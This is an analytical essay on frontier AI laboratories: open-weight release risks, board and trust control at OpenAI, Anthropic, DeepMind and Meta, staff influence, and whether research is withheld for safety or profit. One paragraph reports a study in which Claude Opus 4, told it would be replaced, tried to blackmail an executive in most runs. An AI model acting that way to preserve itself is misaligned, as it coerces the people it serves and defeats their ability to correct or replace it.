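Zuckerberg replies that attackers and defenders would both have the model, but defenders would have far more computing power and sometimes a better model. He cites companies, including Hugging Face, that used open models to repair weaknesses after recent attacks. The example is fair, particularly because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which had not published their weights. Other supporters of openness add that a release should be compared with what a criminal could already do using a search engine or somebody else's model. By that measure, Meta adds little danger when it publishes a model weaker than several Chinese ones that people can already download.

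Zuckerberg's reply is less convincing for biological weapons. A software company can issue a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. He admits that history offers little guidance on this risk, and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials. He also says that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but stopping the next release would not affect the copies already on people's computers.

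Developers may be able to reduce the problem by removing dangerous material before training begins. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the training data. The resulting models still lacked most of that knowledge after extensive retraining, although they could use it if someone supplied the texts in a prompt. It also helps to delay publishing the weights. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model for at least two months before publishing its weights, which gave the company some time to see how people misused it. Both measures make open release safer, but the objection still seems decisive for a model that could really help someone cause mass deaths.

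### Conviction or strategy

Many people doubted Zuckerberg's motives from the start. When he published his 2024 letter, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported suspicions that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI and wanted to undercut the leaders with a free model. If so, Meta would likely have been most open when it was furthest behind and closed its models as it caught up.

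Events since then support only half of this. Meta did withhold the weights of Muse Wonder, the first of its recent models to come near the lead. But it had begun to pull back from publishing weights in the summer of 2025, just after Llama 4 had left it further behind, and it kept the first Muse Spark closed even though OpenAI and Anthropic had better models.

Meta's change in business model explains more. In 2024 it sold no access to its models, and Zuckerberg gave this as a reason Meta could afford to publish them. By July 2026 it was charging developers for Muse Spark through its own service, and it has since added subscriptions to a coding product. It now publishes weights when doing so would take little revenue from that business, either because the model is tiny or because a newer one has replaced it. The licence for the larger model also requires large companies to negotiate with Meta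 before they can build a business on it. European law is unlikely to explain what Meta still publishes, because its exemption for open models does not cover the most capable ones, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Conviction also played some part in Meta's openness. FAIR published its work and gave away its software for nearly a decade before ChatGPT, when Meta was not trying to catch up with anyone in chatbots. That conviction belonged mainly to LeCun and the researchers he hired, who would have been unlikely to join otherwise. In August, Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the return to open models might be an attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors. Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe in openness, but when that belief has conflicted with revenue since 2025, Meta has usually kept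 its weights private.

Commercial self-interest explains DeepSeek's openness less easily. It also sells access to its models, yet since R1 it has published them under a licence that lets competitors sell them without paying DeepSeek. Liang can afford this partly because DeepSeek runs its models so cheaply that many businesses prefer to pay for its service. He apparently gave investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for revenue from these customers in 2026. He promised in 2024 never to switch to closed models and has so far kept that promise. But DeepSeek has not yet had a model clearly ahead of everyone else's, and it took on outside shareholders, who might want to keep such a model secret, only this year.

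## Who controls research decisions: owners, boards, executives or staff

DeepSeek's new shareholders can change its policy on openness only if they have some power over Liang. Control is similarly uncertain at every laboratory whose owners, managers and researchers may want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual legal structures meant to hold them to a public mission even when it costs money. People who trust these structures reason that whoever appoints the directors can remove the chief executive, and that a chief executive who knows this will take the mission seriously.

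Sceptics think that investors and scarce staff control research decisions. A frontier laboratory needs billions of dollars' worth of chips and a few hundred researchers whom any competitor would hire, so investors and employees can overrule a board by threatening to leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers.

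Directors seldom choose research projects at any company. They appoint the chief executive and may be able to stop a launch, but managers decide which teams get computing chips. A company's legal structure therefore affects most research indirectly, through the chief executive.

### What each legal form allows

| Laboratory | Legal form in late November 2026 | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss its head |
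|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) and the founders (normally the other three) | A majority of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet | It has no such board of its own | Sundar Pichai |
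| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent |

OpenAI started as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm, which the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

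Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks and Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap between the boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the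 company's board meetings but cannot vote.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which entitles it to elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic describes the trustees' task as balancing the public's interests with those of its stockholders. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

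The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, but its four directors could outvote the other three to do so, and the trustees could replace them if they refused. This gives the trustees real power over the chief executive but only indirect power over research. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to refer a dangerous release to the board. On paper, OpenAI's committee therefore has a more specific power to stop a model than Anthropic's trustees do.

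Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). During those months the trust's directors no longer had a majority on the board, and Amodei could break most ties.

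Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. Pichai can replace its head, who took over in August. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together long held just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. This helps explain how Meta's policy on open weights could change so quickly in 2025, since he had to persuade hardly anyone else.

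### What Anthropic's listing changed

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no special voting rights. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board. Holders of voting preferred shares, which companies usually sell to investors, elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the remaining four seats.

The listing on 19 November 2026 introduced a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The public can buy Class A shares, but together these can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that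 the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. Employees have a separate class of shares, which lets them vote only on certain protections.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Under the plan, investors lost the right to elect their own director, and the founders gained control of that seat. The trust kept its majority, so its directors can still dismiss Amodei over the founders' objections.

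The founders have to act together to use their share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic can also, according to the report, claim an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rule that only independent directors nominate new ones. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee.

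Anthropic also designed a way to undo the trust. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described "failsafe" provisions that let large majorities of stockholders change the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a legal paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but identified this weakness. loops could not find the provisions in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that they must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in October. If the provisions outlasted the listing and count all votes, stockholders cannot use them without the founders' votes. The founders could then protect the trust from impatient investors or help abolish it.

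In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on the whole structure. Public shareholders cannot vote the directors out, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would hurt employees who are partly paid in shares, and might turn some of them against a costly decision by the trust. OpenAI may face similar pressure before its own listing. The scholar in Fortune's article said that if OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors were willing to pay, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

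### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Of these boards, only OpenAI's has dismissed a chief executive, in November 2023. At that time the non-profit's board controlled the entire company, and investors had no vote. Many people had regarded this arrangement as the strongest safeguard in the industry.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

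By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. He had earlier compiled secret memos about Altman, one of which began with a list of alleged habits headed by "Lying", according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

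The directors had the legal power to make the dismissal. No investor could veto it, and no court overturned it. But the directors could not force anyone to keep working for them, and a laboratory without researchers would have been of little use to the mission. Within four days, they had lost control of the company.

This is strong evidence for the sceptics, although it doesn't show that staff alone hold the power. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had offered to hire them and had the money, computers and rights to OpenAI's technology they needed to continue much the same work. Without that backing, their position would have been far weaker. Many also expected to profit from a planned sale of employees' shares, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt, and loyalty to him surely mattered as well. Nobody can say how many would have signed without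 Microsoft's offer.

The directors also made their position worse by explaining so little. According to OpenAI's summary, a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the dismissal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Some employees might have supported the directors if they had been told about a specific dangerous model. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a board stopped a release for a clear safety reason. Tech Brew reports that the investigators produced no written report, so outsiders cannot examine the review closely.

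Altman's supporters demanded new directors as well as his return, so they clearly valued formal power. Tech Brew reports that his allies have since filled the board. If so, the rules for removing him matter less than they seem to, because the directors are unlikely to want to remove him.

Investors had weakened another of OpenAI's safeguards years before. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted its charter to commit the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came closer to building AGI safely. According to his private notes, as described by Tech Brew, he learned as the 2019 deal with Microsoft closed that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. Amodei now runs a competitor, but he wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI. If the notes are accurate, the clause stayed in the charter after the Microsoft deal had made it nearly useless.

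### Staff influence in 2026

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about the speed of AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The petition warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any one of them from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of development, but it does not ask any company to stop work.

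Much of management joined staff in supporting the petition. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it publicly, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The petition is evidence that staff and leaders at those two laboratories agreed, at least about what to ask of the government, but it provides little evidence of who would prevail if they disagreed.

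Meta is a better test because its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed, while Zuckerberg, who distrusts centralised control, published an objection the same day. A senior researcher could therefore contradict the controlling shareholder in public. The disagreement had no obvious effect on Meta's research, and the company launched its strongest models in October.

Curi found more direct evidence of staff influence at OpenAI. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, but dropped the donation after some researchers openly criticised the group. Researchers and other employees said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a very late stage, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration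 complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

These accounts come partly from people who would like credit for the change and partly from people in official circles who had reason to resent it. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the growing abilities of its models ultimately drove its positions. Executives had other reasons to soften their positions, since the public had become more hostile to AI and some regulation looked inevitable. Even so, the researchers' influence is plausible, because replacing one of them can cost a company a fortune, far more than supporting a bill in Illinois.

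However, these examples all concern politics, and none shows researchers stopping a training run or a launch that executives wanted. The New York Times reported that two employees warned OpenAI's leaders about the security of its tests, but the leaders kept to the schedule. Staff can probably influence a company's public positions more easily than its research, because delaying a model costs much more than changing a public position.

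### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Its spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

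A week later the three published an open letter denying this. They told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that they feared it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reported that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a serious breach of trust, that their safety concerns had played no part in the firings, and that it had not abandoned the commitment.

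Both sides could be partly right. A company that trains dangerous models has to control who sees its secrets, and good intentions do not excuse an employee who ignores the rules. But work with outside evaluators requires sharing sensitive information, and whether a disclosure counts as cooperation or misconduct depends on internal procedures that outsiders cannot inspect. A manager who wanted to remove a critic could also enforce those procedures more strictly than usual. The timing and the researchers' outspokenness make the critics' suspicion reasonable but do not prove it.

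Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported the three researchers' warning that their dismissal could have a "chilling" effect. Whoever is right about the dismissals, if colleagues cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, many will avoid all of them. That would weaken the informal power Curi described, which relies on researchers being willing to disagree in public.

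This case differs from 2023 largely in the number of people involved. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people, but it could easily do without three. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), relaying reporting by TechCrunch, says the dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies. They had too little bargaining power of their own, so they turned to the formal structure. The committee can halt a release, but that power does not allow it to reinstate an employee.

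### Evidence that would settle the dispute

No board, trust or foundation is publicly known to have stopped a profitable release that a frontier laboratory's executives wanted. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next training run, but as far as outsiders know, executives made both decisions. The decisions are evidence of caution among executives, who can reverse them.

Directors may have power even if they have never vetoed a plan, because executives may drop plans they expect the board to refuse. Outsiders would need a recorded disagreement to distinguish such a board from one that approves everything. The clearest evidence would be a case where Anthropic's directors or OpenAI's committee refused a launch, the chief executive objected, and the company obeyed the refusal.

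What happened afterwards would matter as much. If the researchers stayed and investors kept funding the lab, its legal structure would have held where OpenAI's failed in 2023. If hundreds of people left for a competitor and the directors gave way, the sceptics would be right about the most important decisions, whatever the documents allow. The case for relying on legal structure would be weaker still if the committee ordered a halt and executives released the model anyway.

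Less dramatic evidence would also help. Anthropic could publish the full trust agreement, and both companies could disclose when directors asked for changes to a model and whether they got them. The outside evaluators who now work inside some laboratories could report whether serious warnings reached the board. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to make very much public. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a board that quietly prevents a disaster from one that never asks a difficult question.

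## Whether research is withheld for safety or for commercial advantage

Since about 2023, most frontier laboratories have revealed much less about how they build their models. Their leaders say that some research could help people do harm or speed up a race that is already too fast, and that some would help competitors. Both reasons can apply to the same paper. A company that mainly wants to protect its lead also has good reason to talk about danger, because that sounds better than saying it wants to stay ahead.

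### What each explanation predicts

A laboratory that keeps secrets for safety can be expected to withhold dangerous findings, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, but to publish its safety results freely, even embarrassing ones. Publishing them would help competitors make their models less dangerous too. If the motive is commercial advantage, the laboratory can be expected to hide its training methods, which rivals could copy, and anything that makes its products look bad.

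OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

A laboratory might withhold its training methods for commercial advantage or because it worries about the pace of AI, so withholding them is not clear evidence of either motive. In its 2023 statement of views, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. Better evidence is whether a laboratory publishes its own embarrassing safety results and whether it discloses facts that would interest a competitor but could hardly help anybody cause harm, such as the cost of a training run.

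### GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and fake news cheaply. It published a version about a twelfth of the size and a paper on the design. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

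The delay fits the safety explanation well, because OpenAI had no product to protect at the time and explained how to make the kind of model it thought dangerous, even as it withheld its own. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt, and it did bring the company attention. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. If a published method is enough to rebuild a dangerous model, a cautious laboratory has to hide the method as well, and outsiders can then no longer tell whether it is keeping secrets for safety or for commercial advantage.

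OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training data and training method when it released the model in March 2023. Its technical report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Safety would have been the more flattering reason, so his answer is good evidence about the company's motives. OpenAI still published its safety results, in a long system card with examples of harmful answers from early versions of GPT-4.

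Anthropic has published some unflattering results about its own models. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from June 2025, tested Claude Opus 4 as an e-mail manager at an invented company. The messages showed that an executive meant to replace the model and that he was having an affair, and in 96% of the runs the model tried to blackmail him. Several competitors' models behaved almost as badly. But warnings about dangerous AI support Anthropic's case for its own existence, so the study probably harmed it less than a similar one would have harmed Google.

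### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google published the transformer in 2017, and competitors built their businesses on it. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told staff that February to share papers only after the work had gone into products. In 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without releasing its code. More than a thousand scientists protested, and the code came out six months later for non-commercial use. Pushmeet Kohli had openly given the journal a commercial reason, saying that DeepMind needed to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs.

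In April 2025, the Financial Times described much broader restrictions at DeepMind, citing seven of its current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The laboratory had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

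The fixed delay suggests a commercial motive. A method that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous after six months, but a competitive lead might well be gone by then. The leading American companies are usually only months apart, so the embargo would often give Google time to release a model that used a technique before anyone else read about it.

The scientists also said that DeepMind suppressed unflattering research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the laboratory held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, along with research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The best-known example is a blocked paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. The decision is surprising because the paper would have embarrassed a competitor, but managers reportedly feared that it would look hostile,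 and they may have wanted to avoid similar papers about Gemini in return. A safety motive could justify waiting until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, but not a permanent block. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the laboratory did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to respond.

DeepMind replied that it still contributed to open research. According to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the newspaper's report, the company also pointed to the hundreds of papers it publishes every year and said that early clarity saves researchers wasted effort. The last point is fair, because an early refusal is better than one after a year's work. But the reply doesn't contradict the account of the embargo, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed.

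These articles all draw on the same Financial Times investigation, so having several of them doesn't make its claims more credible. Scientists who were angry about a rejected paper were also more likely to talk to a reporter. One of them called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some researchers left because of the restrictions. In most sciences, people build their reputations on published papers, so a researcher whose best work stays secret will find it harder to return to a university.

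Google has not publicly withdrawn the rules, and they probably still apply in some form. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies keeping research private that they might once have shared. Kavukcuoglu's focus on Gemini gives him little reason to relax the rules. In September Google opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum where its own and outside researchers can discuss the biggest questions about AGI. The institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public, according to Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. Explaining research to the public is useful, but it does not require Google to release more of its methods.

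Some of Google's restrictions go beyond papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting on contract clauses that forbid DeepMind staff to criticise the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clauses, and one said their purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce them. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it has already changed the contracts for new staff and does not apply the restriction to former staff. The older contracts remain in dispute. Safety cannot explain a ban on criticism, because the ban covers harmless complaints as well as dangerous secrets.

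Google was also slow to publish its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covers an open letter from 60 British politicians about the delay. People were already using the model before they could read how Google had tested it. The delay may have been due to haste rather than secrecy, but a company that prioritized sharing safety results would have had the report ready.

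### What publication counts can measure

Publication counts might seem to offer a more objective comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) starts from 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a public database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". Because the database missed much of what Anthropic and OpenAI had published, they added papers and research posts from those companies' websites.

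They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. The results for the five companies are below, with the rest of Google's research counted under Google DeepMind.

| Company | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
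| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Google DeepMind published about fifteen times as many papers as OpenAI and received almost four times as many citations. But the average OpenAI paper received almost four times as many citations as the average Google DeepMind paper, and by that measure Google DeepMind falls from first place to fourth. Total citations give a better idea of how much a company has contributed to other people's research, while the average shows how much attention a typical paper gets. A company can raise its average by publishing only its most important work, so stricter publication rules could improve a laboratory's average while other researchers learned less from it.

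A single paper can also change OpenAI's average substantially, because the company has only 64 papers in the data. Strauss and colleagues note that they omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470. Meta's total is probably too low as well, because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website.

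A sudden fall in the number of papers might mean that managers had begun to block more of them. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind was deliberately publishing less, and also that it had changed from a pure research group into the maker of Gemini. Both explanations are plausible, but Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and DeepMind's rules cannot explain the drop at the universities. Perhaps the database did not yet include all the newest papers. Without data from more years, DeepMind's drop is fairly weak support for the Financial Times account.

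About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities, so the companies were not avoiding safety research in general. But only 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI products, including medical use, misinformation and persuasion. They published just six papers on behavioural effects such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction to chatbots.

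Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best data on such harms and the least incentive to study them in public, because the results could be used against them in court. Their argument is reasonable, but the universities' figure was only 6%, so lack of interest or data may explain much of the gap. A count of published papers also cannot distinguish studies that a company suppressed from those nobody began.

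WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two economists leaving. OpenAI defended its economic research as rigorous and said it had expanded the team's work. If WIRED's sources were right, OpenAI was withholding research for commercial reasons rather than for safety, since a forecast of job losses wouldn't help an attacker but could hurt a company that sells automation.

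### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, not how many papers they write. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored AI developers three times since 2023 on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 36 covered its use and effects after release. Two people scored each answer separately, and companies could challenge the results.

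*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

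The change in the average is misleading because the team scored different companies in the two years. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new to the index, and all four scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. They pulled the overall average down to 41. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points on average, to 49. Among those nine, the frontier laboratories fell much further. The average for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI dropped from 52 to 34, partly offset by rises of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer, which sells AI to businesses.

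The indicators had also changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some were deliberately made harder. A company could previously earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, but now it had to name the abilities it had specifically trained for. The team did not rescore the companies on the old indicators, so nobody can calculate how much of the decline came from the change.

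The harder questions could easily account for all of the declines at Google and Anthropic, which lost six and five points. They are a poor explanation for Meta's loss of 29, because IBM and Writer did much better on the same questions. Wan and colleagues also found that companies had stopped disclosing some information. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

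Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. The company did not submit a report in 2025, so the team compiled one from public sources, and companies that did not submit reports scored about half as much as those that did. The team also judged Mistral by Medium 3, its closed flagship at the time, because the open Mistral Large 3 came out too late for the index.

The detailed scores are more useful than the totals for separating the two motives. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points for disclosing their computing power, but 60% of the points on risks and 80% on the safeguards in their models. This is roughly what we would expect if they were withholding research for safety. Google earned 11% on computing power, 20% on risks and 40% on safeguards. Meta had published its model's weights but earned 22% on computing power, 20% on risks and nothing on safeguards, so a company that is open about a model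 is not necessarily open about its dangers.

But companies also withheld information that no attacker needs. Ten of the 13, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training their models. Only IBM and Writer gave the cost of building theirs. In its entries for 27 indicators, Anthropic stated that it kept the information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It had given a very different reason in 2023 for not publishing capability research. Some of the 27 presumably concern harmless business facts, which companies normally keep secret, but Anthropic didn't cite safety for the rest either, though it could have.

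Google gave both reasons. It said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and, combined with other details, help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its approach. The second concern isn't absurd, but Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for it. A company worried mainly about attackers would probably be more reluctant to disclose its security arrangements than its electricity use.

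### New disclosures in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining losses on its own code in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Zarkesh took these figures as an offer to cooperate. A lower loss means better prediction, and the non-profit evaluator METR used the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders could see that progress had sped up sharply, which matters to anyone who wants governments or companies to control its pace.

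A company protecting its commercial secrets would not normally publish these figures, since competitors can learn from them how far ahead OpenAI is and how much improvement to aim for. But the trend was likely to impress investors before OpenAI's expected listing, and OpenAI revealed how much its models had improved without explaining how. Nobody outside the company has the code it used as test text, so a competitor cannot measure its own models on exactly the same scale. The release is still unusually informative, and commercial interest alone does not explain it very well.

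Mathematics has made it easier to publish a result without its method. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. An internal Claude model found the main algorithm for Anthropic's refutation without human help.

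In most experimental sciences, researchers must describe their methods so that others can repeat the work and trust the results. A machine-checked proof removes that need, because anyone with a computer can verify it without knowing how its author found it. Mathematicians can also build on it, and Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis within days. The laboratories therefore get full credit for the discoveries and can keep secret how they trained the models that made them. This secrecy helps a company against its competitors, but a company that feared faster progress in AI would also keep its training methods secret.

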